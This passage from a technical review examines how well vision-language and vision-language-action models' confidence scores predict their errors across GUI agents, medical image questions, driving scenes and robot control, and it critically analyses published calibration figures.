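The best method for one kind of model is a poor guide to the best method for another. Kumar and colleagues ranked the eight methods that work with every model, and the rankings for an open model and for the commercial models had an average correlation of only 0.08. When they ranked all 27 methods for the same open model on different sets of clicks, the average correlation was 0.79. An engineer who changes the model should therefore test the methods again.

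They also tried to draw a circle around each click that would contain the center of the target 90% of the time. The circles for open models mostly achieved that rate, but on ScreenSpot-Pro the basic version needed a radius of 833 to 1,547 pixels. A circle that large covers much of the screen, so it barely helps identify the right button.

### From single clicks to whole tasks

All the GUI-grounding tests above score one click at a time and supply a correct instruction for each. In a real task, the agent also decides what to click. If it accurately clicks "Delete" when it should have chosen "Archive", its GUI-grounding score would not fall. Zhang and colleagues name planning as the main thing their work leaves out.

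Combining the scores over a task is also difficult. If clicks are independent and confidences are calibrated, multiplying the confidences gives the chance that every click succeeds. Multiplying HyperClick's scores doesn't give this chance. Ten correct clicks with a closeness of 0.61 each would give a product of 0.7%.

One way around this is to train the agent to state, at every step, the chance that the whole attempt will succeed. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, did this with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in text-only environments, such as a simulated household and an online shop. Training penalized the squared difference between each stated chance and the final result.

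In the simulated household, the ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and task success did not drop. The AUROC over the first three steps rose by 0.05 to 0.10, depending on the version of the reward, compared with 0.02 for training on the format alone.

Much of what the agent learned was which tasks are hard. It could often predict from the first step that it would fail, but it was much worse at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task. Like the VLMs that seem to judge the question instead of the answer, such an agent would have trouble noticing a wrong click partway through a task.

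Tests on whole tasks can also make a confidence score look better than it is. In a separate experiment on recorded attempts, Hathidara found that training raised the AUROC from 0.52 to 0.68 in the household and from 0.46 to 0.85 in the shop. A simple formula that used only the step number and the length of the reply reached 0.79 and 0.80. Failed attempts tend to run longer, so a late step suggests failure regardless of the agent's stated confidence. After a correction for step number and reply length, the trained scores still had AUROCs of 0.63 and 0.81, while the untrained ones were near chance.

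## Answering questions about medical images

A doctor might ask a VLM whether a scan shows a fracture, which organ looks abnormal, or what kind of scan it is. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open general-purpose models on 2,012 such questions from three public radiology datasets: VQA-RAD, SLAKE and VQA-Med-2019. A third of the questions have yes-or-no answers, and the rest require a short free-text answer.

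The researchers mainly measured consistency confidence, using the most common of 20 sampled answers to each question.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Error-detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.562 | 0.860 | 0.658 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.605 | 0.943 | 0.612 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.651 | 0.954 | 0.601 |
| InternVL3-2B | 0.554 | 0.774 | 0.752 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.618 | 0.811 | 0.730 |
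| InternVL3-38B | 0.549 | 0.767 | 0.714 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 0.434 | 0.640 | 0.670 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 0.472 | 0.751 | 0.632 |

All eight models were overconfident, by 19 to 34 percentage points. The grading exaggerates this somewhat. In a sample with many disputed cases, the language model that graded the free-text answers rejected about a quarter of the answers that a human expert accepted. But the models were also overconfident by 7 to 22 points on yes-or-no answers, which are easy to grade.

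Qwen3-VL-32B is an extreme example. On the 355 yes-or-no questions in SLAKE, its average confidence was 1.000, but its accuracy was 80.3%. Its samples almost never disagreed, so the AUROC was 0.500 and its confidence could not be used to tell which fifth of the answers was wrong.

### Larger models and other prompts

Byun and colleagues conclude that larger models are not necessarily better calibrated. The AUROCs are more discouraging than that, because they fell with every increase in size in all three families. Larger models may simply repeat their mistakes more consistently. (InternVL3-38B's results are a little doubtful, since its accuracy on the free answers in VQA-Med-2019 was 17%, compared with 42% for the 8-billion-parameter version.)

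The researchers also tried six prompts that asked models to state their confidence. These included a warning about punishment for confident errors, a request for three guesses with probabilities, and a scale of phrases such as "highly likely". None helped consistently, though for the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, asking for three guesses lowered the average ECE on free answers from 0.419 to 0.356.

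Asking InternVL3-8B for its confidence in a separate turn seemed to result in very poor calibration, with an ECE of 0.906 on free answers. An overconfident model can have an ECE that high only if it gets less than a tenth of the questions right, but this model got more than half right with the ordinary prompt. The separate-turn prompt did not ask for a short answer, so the grader may have rejected long answers that were correct.

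The effect of step-by-step reasoning depended on the model. When the models reasoned before each sampled answer, the AUROC on free answers rose from 0.64 to 0.77 for both Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-VL-32B, but it fell from 0.71 to 0.63 for LLaVA-NeXT-7B. Reasoning also made each free answer about 20 times as long.

### Rescaling with Platt scaling

An engineer can leave the prompt alone and correct the numbers afterwards. Platt scaling, a method from 1999, does this in three steps:

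1. Collect some answers with known outcomes and note the confidence $c$ of each.
2. Find the constants $a$ and $b$ for which the formula below best predicts those outcomes.
3. Put the confidence of every new answer through the same formula.

$$c' = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(ac+b)}}$$

If the best constants are $a = 4$ and $b = -3.5$, a confidence of 1.0 becomes 0.62, 0.9 becomes 0.52 and 0.7 becomes 0.33.

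Byun and colleagues fitted the constants for Platt scaling on part of the data and tested them on the rest. Averaged over the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.243 to 0.038 on yes-or-no questions and from 0.419 to 0.042 on free answers. A version of the ECE that puts the same number of answers in each bin fell less, to about 0.10 for both. By both measures, Platt scaling improved calibration far more than any prompt did.

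Scaling does not improve error detection, however. If a wrong answer has a confidence of 0.9 and a right one 0.7, scaling changes them to 0.52 and 0.33, and the wrong answer still ranks higher. The formula gives a higher output for every higher input as long as $a$ is positive, so the ranking and the AUROC stay the same.

InternVL3-8B's stated confidence on yes-or-no questions had an AUROC of 0.522 both before and after scaling. Because that signal is so weak, scaling can do little more than give every answer a confidence close to the model's average accuracy, as with Model A in the first section.

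Platt scaling could make confidence estimates worse on harder cases, as Ferdous's correction fitted on clean photographs did. This could happen, for example, if a hospital fitted the scaling on routine scans and then received sicker patients.

### A second signal that can change the order

To move a confident error below a hesitant right answer, the formula needs some information besides the confidence. Byun and colleagues added a hallucination score, which estimates how likely an answer is to lack support in the image. The model answers ten times from the original image and ten times from a slightly altered copy. A program groups the answers by meaning and computes an entropy from the contrast between the two sets. Their method, hallucination-aware calibration, adds this score $h$ to the Platt formula:

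$$c' = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(ac+bh+d)}}$$

The fitted $b$ was never positive, so a higher hallucination score never raised the result. For example, if $a = 4$, $b = -3$ and $d = -2$, a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.9 and a hallucination score of 0.8 gets 0.31. A right answer with a confidence of 0.7 and a hallucination score of 0.1 gets 0.62, so it now ranks above the wrong one.

The method raised the AUROC by an average of 5.3 percentage points across all eight models. The gain was largest, at 10.1 points, for stated confidence on free answers. The table gives AUROCs on free answers for three of the models.

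| Model | Stated, alone / with score | Consistency, alone / with score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.710 / 0.771 | 0.643 / 0.750 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.614 / 0.742 | 0.764 / 0.789 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 0.603 / 0.703 | 0.706 / 0.725 |

The gain of 10.1 points overstates the need for the hallucination score. The score requires 20 extra answers, and anyone willing to generate those could use consistency confidence instead. For InternVL3-8B and LLaVA-NeXT-7B, consistency alone did better than stated confidence combined with the hallucination score. The case for the method is stronger with Qwen3-VL-8B, because its samples often agreed on a wrong answer and the altered image helped to detect those errors.

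On yes-or-no questions, the hallucination score predicted errors poorly, and adding it helped some models and hurt others. Replacing it with the gap between the model's internal scores for "yes" and "no" raised the AUROC by a further 0.150 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.063 for InternVL3-8B. This gap is calculated from the same numbers as token-probability confidence and requires no sampling.

Hallucination-aware calibration needs few checked answers. Most of the benefit came from the first 10 to 25, and adding more beyond 100 to 200 helped little.

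### Training with black images and altered options

In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to state better confidences on multiple-choice questions. The models were MedGemma-4B, which Google built for medicine, and Qwen2-VL-7B. Each training question came in four versions, which paired either the real image or a black one with either the original options or altered ones. A program altered the options by shuffling them and replacing the wrong ones with options from similar questions.

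The model answered each version ten times, and the share of right answers became the target for its stated confidence. Another part of the training compares two versions, $j$ and $k$, that differ in only one respect:

$$L_\text{align} = \bigl[(c_j - c_k) - (a_j - a_k)\bigr]^2$$

Here $c$ is the model's confidence and $a$ is the share of its answers that are right. If the model is right 8 times out of 10 with the scan and 3 out of 10 with a black image, its confidence should drop by 0.5 when the black image replaces the scan.

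This training can leave the model highly confident in a mirage, an answer given without an image, when that answer is correct. If clues in the text let the model get 8 out of 10 right with a black image as well as with the real one, the training does not lower its confidence for the black image.

The table shows the results for MedGemma, which the researchers trained only on questions from OmniMedVQA.

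| Test set | Accuracy, before / after | ECE, before / after | AUROC, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA | 0.705 / 0.805 | 0.146 / 0.184 | 0.628 / 0.926 |
| PMC-VQA | 0.455 / 0.463 | 0.445 / 0.097 | 0.533 / 0.640 |
| MedXpertQA | 0.238 / 0.234 | 0.656 / 0.184 | 0.486 / 0.514 |

The AUROC of 0.926 is high, but it depends on the test questions resembling the training data. When the researchers trained MedGemma on PMC-VQA instead, its AUROC on OmniMedVQA was only 0.728.

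The ECE on OmniMedVQA got worse because the model became underconfident. One training term pulls every confidence towards 0.5 to stop the model from stating only extreme values. With the weights used for MedGemma, this term and the accuracy target would by themselves favor a confidence of $0.2p + 0.4$ for an answer with probability $p$ of being right, so even an answer certain to be right would get only 0.6. The comparison between versions widens the range, but the average confidence on OmniMedVQA was still about 0.64, below the accuracy of 0.805.

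Senoglu and colleagues also simulated a system that makes a recommendation only when its confidence is high enough. They report results per 100 "patients", which are actually benchmark questions. On OmniMedVQA, the trained MedGemma made 71 right and 3 wrong recommendations. On MedXpertQA, a set of very hard questions, it made 25 wrong recommendations, compared with 76 before training.

The AUROC on MedXpertQA was close to chance, so the drop from 76 to 25 came mostly from the model making fewer recommendations, not better ones. About three-quarters of those it still made were probably wrong.

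In another simulation, the system sent answers with very low confidence to a clinician. On OmniMedVQA, it flagged 10.6% of answers. More than 90% of those were errors, but half of all errors went unflagged.

### Reading confidence from a frozen model

Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Confidence*, took the opposite approach and kept confidence out of training. They trained Qwen3-VL-2B and MedGemma1.5-4B on SLAKE, rewarding only right answers. This made the models' stated confidence uninformative. In one run, Qwen stated full confidence for 1,060 of the 1,061 test questions, and MedGemma did for all of them.

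Their system, DualRead, then freezes the model and estimates confidence from its activations at two points. Before the answer begins, a small classifier predicts whether the model can answer the question correctly. After the answer ends, two more classifiers judge the answer, one by comparing it with the parts of the image whose activations resemble it most. DualRead averages the before and after estimates on the log-odds scale. Accuracy stays the same because DualRead doesn't change the answers.

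The table compares DualRead's AUROC with those of stated confidence and an older method that uses a single classifier on a middle layer.

| Confidence | Qwen, SLAKE | Qwen, six other sets | MedGemma, SLAKE | MedGemma, six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 0.535 | 0.507 | 0.506 | 0.502 |
| Single classifier | 0.942 | 0.697 | 0.942 | 0.687 |
| DualRead | 0.952 | 0.666 | 0.947 | 0.647 |

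The activations clearly still contained information about errors when the stated confidence no longer did. But DualRead's extra parts added little on SLAKE, and the simpler classifier did better on unfamiliar questions. Much of the success on SLAKE also seems to come from recognizing hard questions, because the estimate made before the answer reached an AUROC of 0.926 for Qwen and 0.914 for MedGemma by itself.

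In their other test, Xie and colleagues check whether a model's confidence depends on the image. They keep the question but replace the scan with a real one that has a different correct answer. Among the cases where the model was right about the original scan and wrong about the replacement, they measure how often its confidence was higher for the original. Ties count as half, so a model whose confidence depends only on the wording of the question scores 0.5, no better than chance.

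In the strictest version, the model must also give the same answer both times, such as "no" for a patient without a fracture and "no" for a patient with one. On SLAKE, DualRead scored 0.738 for Qwen and 0.786 for MedGemma, so it did respond to the scan. Stated confidence scored 0.507 and 0.504 because it was always at its maximum and could not fall.

On unfamiliar sets, DualRead's scores on the strict test dropped to 0.561 and 0.683 and varied widely between training runs. Before any of this training, Qwen's own confidence, computed from the probabilities of the possible ratings, had a higher AUROC on the six unfamiliar sets (0.696) than DualRead did (0.666). The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Qwen's answers before training were different and slightly less accurate. Still, for new kinds of questions, preserving the original signal during training might be better than reconstructing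 it afterwards. DualRead also needs access to activations, so it can't be used with most commercial models.

### Confident errors by commercial models

*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* is a benchmark of difficult cases in which the reader has to name the diagnosis. In its first version (2025), GPT-5 got 45% of the MRI cases right, compared with 98% for radiologists and 58% for trainees. On X-rays, GPT-5 got 31%, while radiologists got 89%.

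The second version has 200 cases and compares confidence levels and "I don't know" answers. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, several leading commercial models misdiagnosed many cases with high confidence. Open and medical models attempted nearly every case and were often wrong. The cases in the first version were chosen for their difficulty, so the share of confident errors in routine work could be much lower.

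Photographs of skin problems pose a different difficulty because experts disagree about them. In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, Dolphin and Knowles (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o-mini on 78 cases that three dermatologists had reviewed. The models rated their confidence from 1 to 5, but the ratings were too high and had almost no relation to how hard a case was.

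"Too high" here means higher than the rate of agreement with dermatologists, which is an unreliable standard. A dermatologist's own first diagnosis matched the consensus of the other two only 28.6% of the time, and Gemini's matched it 29.1% of the time. The panel was also less decisive than usual on the 78 cases. The lack of any relation between confidence and difficulty is therefore more troubling, since a useful confidence estimate should at least be lower for cases on which experts disagree.

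### How clinicians react to a displayed confidence

A poor confidence score does harm only if it changes what someone does. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), 28 clinicians diagnosed breast ultrasound images with help from an AI system. High confidence scores increased their trust but led them to follow wrong advice, which lowered their accuracy. Low scores made them slower and less likely to agree with the system.

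The AI system was a specialized classifier, not a VLM. All participants went through the conditions in the same order, so practice or fatigue could explain some of the differences.

In a much larger data set of chest X-rays, 227 radiologists made about 40,000 decisions about treatment or follow-up. Patel, in a student abstract, found that the odds of recommending either were 15.7 times as high when the AI's confidence was above its median. Most of this association may arise because an AI system is likely to be more confident where disease is obvious, and radiologists would treat those patients anyway. The study also assigned AI help at random, and this help raised the odds by only 6% when radiologists also had the patient's history.

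AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* summarizes a *Radiology* study of chest imaging in which good explanations from a language model led readers to accept more of its correct advice, but possibly also more of its incorrect advice. High model confidence was associated with correct decisions, and expertise seemed to protect readers from being persuaded by the model's errors.

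The format of the explanation also affects diagnostic accuracy. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned explanation formats to radiologists, who made 2,020 assessments. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports that step-by-step reasoning led to the most accurate diagnoses, while a list of possible diagnoses made radiologists more likely to follow a wrong suggestion. This is a little surprising, because doctors are used to such lists, and a list might seem a natural way to express uncertainty.

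AI advice can also weaken image readers' sense of when they are wrong. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection*, a study of early tooth decay, readers without AI help were more confident in their right assessments than in their wrong ones. With AI help they became more confident in both, and the difference shrank for students and general dentists. It remained clearer for dental radiologists.

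*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* describes dermatologists who mostly ignored the AI rather than over-relying on it. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer in only 139 of 1,384 cases. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 487 of 569 cases. A better confidence score could help dermatologists like these mainly by making them more likely to accept correct advice.

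### Benchmark errors and harm to patients

The overconfidence of 19 to 34 points that Byun and colleagues measured doesn't show how many patients would be harmed. A wrong answer harms a patient only if a clinician believes it and acts on it, and nobody else catches the mistake in time. Many benchmark questions also have little bearing on treatment, yet mistaking an MRI scan for a CT scan lowers accuracy as much as missing a tumor does. A model with a good average could therefore still be dangerous if its few confident errors concerned serious diseases.

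Research on specialized systems gives an idea of what better evidence would look like. *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department* compares inexperienced doctors' diagnoses with and without a fracture detector. The detector led them to correct 4.1% of their diagnoses and to change another 1.5% from right to wrong, and missed fractures fell from 129 to 100. These figures cover the errors the detector introduced as well as those it fixed, but not what happened to the children afterwards.

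None of the VLM studies above followed patients. A convincing trial would randomly show or hide the model's confidence during clinical work and record missed diagnoses, delayed treatment and unnecessary procedures. It should report serious conditions separately, because an average over all questions can hide errors on them. It should also run long enough to include new scanners and a changing mix of patients, since a threshold or Platt correction that worked in the first month may fail by the twelfth.

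## Driving and robot control

There is little time to check a model's answer before a moving car or robot arm acts on it, whereas a radiologist can look at a scan again first. The model's confidence score therefore has to be useful early and fall when the camera image gets worse.

Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, tested five models with up to 10 billion parameters on four sets of questions about road scenes. For each clean image, a program made copies with artificial glare, fog, motion blur and lens occlusion (blurred patches like those caused by dirt on the lens). The models answered questions, such as how many cars are in view, but did not control a car.

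### Confidence under glare

DriveFusionQA-4B specializes in questions about driving, and Nvidia designed Alpamayo-1.5-10B to plan a car's path. The other three models are general-purpose. The table gives results on clean images and on images with glare for NuScenes-QA-mini, a set of 1,117 open-ended questions about the objects around a car.

| Model | Accuracy, clean / glare | ECE, clean / glare | AUROC, clean / glare |
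|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1% / 29.5% | 0.495 / 0.634 | 0.670 / 0.600 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 38.0% / 29.8% | 0.547 / 0.633 | 0.635 / 0.551 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.5% / 37.2% | 0.295 / 0.404 | 0.647 / 0.521 |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 50.0% / 45.1% | 0.191 / 0.219 | 0.517 / 0.552 |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35.3% / 36.4% | 0.238 / 0.220 | 0.616 / 0.549 |

Glare lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy by 12.6 percentage points and raised its expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.139. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 0.92 on clean images and 0.93 under glare. Gemma4-E4B shows the same pattern. Neither model became less confident as it made more errors, much like the small models that Ferdous tested on dark food photographs.

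The other kinds of image damage had milder effects. Qwen3.5-9B still got 40.6% right in fog, and LLaVA-OneVision's AUROC in fog was 0.642, almost the same as on clean images.

### Two signals behind one set of results

The ECE and the AUROC in this study rate different signals. The AUROC comes from an uncertainty score that Park, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *VAUQ*, designed for VLMs:

$$s = H - \alpha\,(H_\text{masked} - H)$$

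$H$ is the average entropy of the token probabilities in the answer. $H_\text{masked}$ is the same quantity after the program removes the parts of the image that the model attended to most, and $\alpha$ is a weight, set to 2 here. If removing those parts makes the model much less certain, the answer probably depended on them, and the uncertainty score goes down. Mammen and colleagues do not explain how they computed the separate confidence used for the ECE and the Brier score.

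This matters most for DriveFusionQA-4B on DrivingVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from French driving theory tests. On clean images, the model had the lowest ECE of the five, 0.135, and an AUROC of 0.490, which is chance level. Mammen and colleagues suggest that its confidence may be reasonable on average but is not very useful for finding errors. The ECE and AUROC aren't enough to show this, because they weren't computed from the same confidence. If the Brier score uses the same confidence as the ECE, it gives the conclusion some support, because it was 0.272 and a constant confidence with the same ECE would score 0.268.

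On general image questions, Park and colleagues found that the uncertainty score worked better than stated confidence for Qwen2.5-VL 7B, with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.78 compared with 0.52 to 0.56. On DrivingVQA, its AUROC never exceeded 0.573 for any model or kind of image damage, and damaging the images changed accuracy by at most 2.2 percentage points. The models may have answered mostly from traffic rules and the wording of the questions, but a test without images would be needed to confirm this.

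The other two sets add little. On STRIDE-QA Bench, which asks for distances and directions, no model got more than 20% right. The fourth set has only 50 questions, so one answer changes accuracy by 2 points.

### Answering without the necessary views

In *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das (2026) removed evidence instead of obscuring it. They asked the models each question twice, once with all the camera views and moments in time needed to answer it and once with some of them missing. For example, a single frame may show a car clearly but not whether it is moving. The models could abstain.

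Five models still answered between 30% and 71% of the questions when evidence was missing. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 83% of the questions about motion correctly when it had the full evidence, but it both did so and abstained when the evidence was incomplete on only 1% of them.

Training on both versions of each question cut these unsupported answers to below 2% in the two models trained this way. Accuracy with full evidence also rose, from 67% to 82% for Gemma-4-12B. But the training and test questions came from the same collection of recordings and templates, so the models may have learned which combinations of question and views require abstention in this benchmark.

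### A collision monitor with a target for missed dangers

A VLM can also judge a planned movement before the car makes it. In *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) drew the planned path onto the front camera image and asked two open models whether the path was safe. A path counted as unsafe if following it for 2.5 seconds in a driving simulator caused a collision.

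The models' own verdicts were nearly useless as alarms. Qwen3-VL-8B called only 4.6% of the unsafe paths unsafe, and Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason2-8B called 39.1% of them unsafe. Marques and colleagues therefore added a monitor that leaves the model unchanged and works in four steps:

1. A linear classifier estimates the probability of a collision from the model's activations.
2. Each held-out path that did lead to a collision gets a score, one minus that probability.
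3. For a permitted miss rate $\alpha$ and $n$ such paths, the threshold is the score at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ from the bottom. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and 99 paths, that is the 90th smallest.
4. A new path triggers an alarm if its score is at or below the threshold.

The monitor does the same for the label "safe", so its output is a set that can contain either label, both or neither. It also adjusts the thresholds for each scene by giving more weight to held-out scenes with similar activations.

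| Method | Unsafe paths missed, Qwen / Cosmos | False alarms on safe paths, Qwen / Cosmos |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own verdict | 95.4% / 60.9% | 0.3% / 1.9% |
| Monitor, same threshold for every scene | 22.5% / 19.5% | 27.7% / 30.4% |
| Monitor, threshold adjusted to the scene | 10.4% / 11.6% | 51.8% / 44.5% |

The full monitor came close to its target of missing at most 10%, but about three-quarters of its alarms were false. A car that braked at every alarm would make little progress, so an alarm would at most be a reason to check the path by other means.

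The version of the monitor in the second row missed about twice as many unsafe paths as the guarantee allows, although the guarantee should hold for that version too. Like the guarantees for clicks, it requires held-out and new cases to be exchangeable. They may not have been here, because the test scenarios were new and neighboring video frames resemble one another. The full monitor depends on the same assumption, and Marques and colleagues note that its results are sensitive to the settings of the scene adjustment. Its miss rate of 10.4% is therefore a good result on one set of simulated scenarios, and the rate on real roads could be much higher.

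### Reading confidence from motor commands

Some robots use a VLM as a planner, which writes a list of steps for other software to carry out. The planner can decline an instruction, but it usually doesn't. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) gave planners 6,069 impossible or unclear instructions, such as putting a keyboard inside a cup. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, declined 39.0% of them, and Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview, which Google made for robots, declined 16.5%. Better prompting raised the robotics model's rate to 93.6%. A planner that refused everything would score 100% on this test, so the 93.6% is convincing only if the model also rarely refuses ordinary instructions.

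A vision-language-action (VLA) model outputs the motor commands itself. At each step, the open model OpenVLA takes the camera image and the instruction and outputs seven tokens. Six describe the arm's next movement and one opens or closes the gripper. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, explain that current VLA models can't reliably answer questions in words about their confidence. Consistency confidence is also impractical, since a robot can't repeat a whole task several times to see whether the attempts agree.

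That leaves token probabilities. Zollo and Zemel average the probabilities of the tokens in a command, as Ferdous did for the tokens of an answer. This average measures the model's confidence in its next movement, but the user wants to know whether the task will succeed. The two can differ widely. For example, after a robot knocks over a bottle, the model may be quite confident about the next arm movement even if the task is unlikely to succeed.

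### Success rates and calibration error

Zollo and Zemel tested four VLA models on simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, such as placing a bowl on a plate. Counting compressed versions of OpenVLA, they tested 22 combinations of model and task group, with 500 attempts each. They mainly used the model's confidence before its first movement, when stopping is still safe. The table shows six of the combinations.

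| Model | Task group | Success rate | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Object | 88.0% | 0.060 | 0.108 |
| OpenVLA | Spatial | 82.8% | 0.088 | 0.150 |
| OpenVLA | Goal | 75.8% | 0.151 | 0.207 |
| OpenVLA | LIBERO-10 | 53.2% | 0.381 | 0.398 |
| NORA | Goal | 88.0% | 0.065 | 0.111 |
| NORA | Object | 96.0% | 0.210 | 0.090 |

For OpenVLA and MolmoAct, a higher success rate went with a lower expected calibration error (ECE). NORA and UniVLA showed no clear trend. NORA had a high ECE, 0.210, on the tasks it did best because it was underconfident. It succeeded 96% of the time on those tasks, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.04 of that error.

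If OpenVLA was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was between 0.91 and 0.94 in all four groups, so its ECE fell mainly because its success rate rose towards that nearly constant level. A constant confidence in each group with the same ECE would give Brier scores of 0.109, 0.150, 0.206 and 0.394, almost the same as the actual ones. Zollo and Zemel made a similar comparison and also found mostly small differences in Brier score, though they conclude that average confidence explains only part of the trend.

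They report no AUROC, but *CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) reports one for OpenVLA on LIBERO-10. Godwin took the confidence of the least certain of the seven tokens at each step and averaged these values up to step 130 and up to step 260. The mean AUROC was 0.449, so this confidence did not help predict which attempts would fail.

### Confidence during a task

In the three task groups that Zollo and Zemel followed over time, OpenVLA's calibration improved until about halfway through an attempt. The ECE and Brier score fell sharply up to that point, then leveled off or rose again. The gap in confidence between successful and failed attempts was also widest around the middle. Towards the end, the model's confidence in its next movement could be high even when the attempt had already failed.

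Averaging all the confidences so far lowered the Brier score throughout the task but generally raised the ECE. The average ranked failed attempts lower but was still far too high for them. As with Model B in the first section, a user could act on the ranking but shouldn't trust the number itself.

Zollo and Zemel illustrate a possible stopping rule with a robot that has to put a wine bottle on a rack. The robot would stop if it was near an object and its confidence was in the lowest tenth for that stage of the task. The rule would have stopped the robot before it knocked the bottle over in one attempt, but it would also have interrupted a successful grasp in another. Using the rule during a task would also require an estimate of progress, because the researchers calculated each stage from the attempt's final length, which isn't known until the attempt ends.

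### Rewording the instruction and rescaling each dimension

Zollo and Zemel's first remedy is to reword the instruction in 20 ways, such as "lift the black bowl" for "pick up the black bowl", and average the resulting confidences. The robot still follows the original instruction. On the Spatial tasks, averaging lowered OpenVLA's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.088 to 0.053 but made little difference for the other three models.

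The Brier score for OpenVLA fell only from 0.150 to 0.145. A drop in average confidence from about 0.92 to 0.88 would be enough to explain this. The rewordings therefore seem to have made an overconfident model generally less confident, with little sign that they helped identify the attempts that would fail.

The second remedy is a version of Platt scaling, the rescaling method from the section on medical images, with separate constants for each dimension of the movement. Some dimensions had up to twice the ECE of others, so a single correction fits poorly. Separate constants lowered the ECE by almost 20% in some cases compared with ordinary Platt scaling. Unlike ordinary Platt scaling, they can also change how the attempts rank by confidence, but without AUROCs it is unclear whether the new ranking is better.

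Godwin instead trained OpenVLA to be more confident in successful attempts than in failed ones at the same task. The AUROC rose from 0.449 to 0.733, but the average number of successes in 100 test attempts fell from 58 to 55. A linear classifier on the original model's activations reached an AUROC of 0.644 without affecting the robot's movements. The gap between 0.644 and 0.733 could be due to chance.

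### Confidence from familiar situations

Many newer VLA models produce continuous movements without tokens, so they have no token probabilities to average. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the model's activations to estimate confidence, measuring how closely the current situation resembles those in successful demonstrations.

The method assigns a random list of +1s and −1s to every moment of every demonstration and trains a small network to predict the list from the activations and the step number. If a situation occurs $n$ times with different lists, the best prediction is the average of those lists, whose mean squared entry is expected to be $1/n$. Predictions are therefore close to zero for familiar situations and larger in magnitude for unfamiliar ones. Platt scaling, fitted on successful and failed attempts, converts this magnitude into a probability of success.

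The table shows the results halfway through the task for π0.5, a model without action tokens.

| Method | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success rate for every attempt | 0.017 | 0.094 | 0.500 |
| Linear classifier trained on outcomes | 0.056 | 0.072 | 0.731 |
| VLAConf | 0.062 | 0.068 | 0.876 |

The constant prediction had by far the best ECE, although it can't distinguish failures from successes. Huang and colleagues tested Zollo and Zemel's reworded instructions with Platt scaling on a variant of OpenVLA, and they see a similar problem there. Halfway through the task, that method had a better ECE than VLAConf (0.028 versus 0.119) but a worse Brier score (0.165 versus 0.107). VLAConf was also about 11 times as fast, at 65 milliseconds per estimate.

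Before the first movement, the Brier scores were 0.170 for the reworded instructions and 0.161 for VLAConf. Predicting each task group's success rate for every attempt in that group would have scored about 0.167 and 0.163 on the same attempts, so neither method provided much information about an individual attempt in advance.

VLAConf's advantage halfway through may be partly an artifact. Huang and colleagues measured progress through a successful attempt relative to the time of success, but a failed attempt normally runs until time is up, so its halfway point comes at a later step. VLAConf receives the step number, and without it, the Brier score on the OpenVLA variant was 0.166, no better than that of the reworded instructions. Hathidara's results with text-only agents showed how well the step number alone can predict failure. Comparing attempts at the same step, as Godwin did, would avoid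 the problem.

Huang and colleagues also used the score to decide when π0.5 should briefly hand control to a better model. Help in 10% of 300 attempts raised the success rate from 88.7% to 94.7%, while help in a random 9% raised it only to 89.7%. With help in 30% of attempts, the success rate was only 92.0%. They chose which attempts to help using complete recordings, which a robot doesn't have while it is still performing the task.

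The last test used a real robot arm in 151 attempts at three tasks. The arm succeeded in 48 of 50 attempts at placing a cup on a table, 43 of 53 at putting a toy duck in a cooker and 24 of 48 at folding a towel. VLAConf's Brier scores, where lower is better, were 0.053, 0.155 and 0.271. Predicting each task's success rate for every attempt would have scored better on all three, at 0.038, 0.153 and 0.250. VLAConf's scores therefore reflect which tasks are hard and give no evidence that it can distinguish good attempts from bad ones, although Huang and colleagues conclude that the signal "remains informative" on a real robot.
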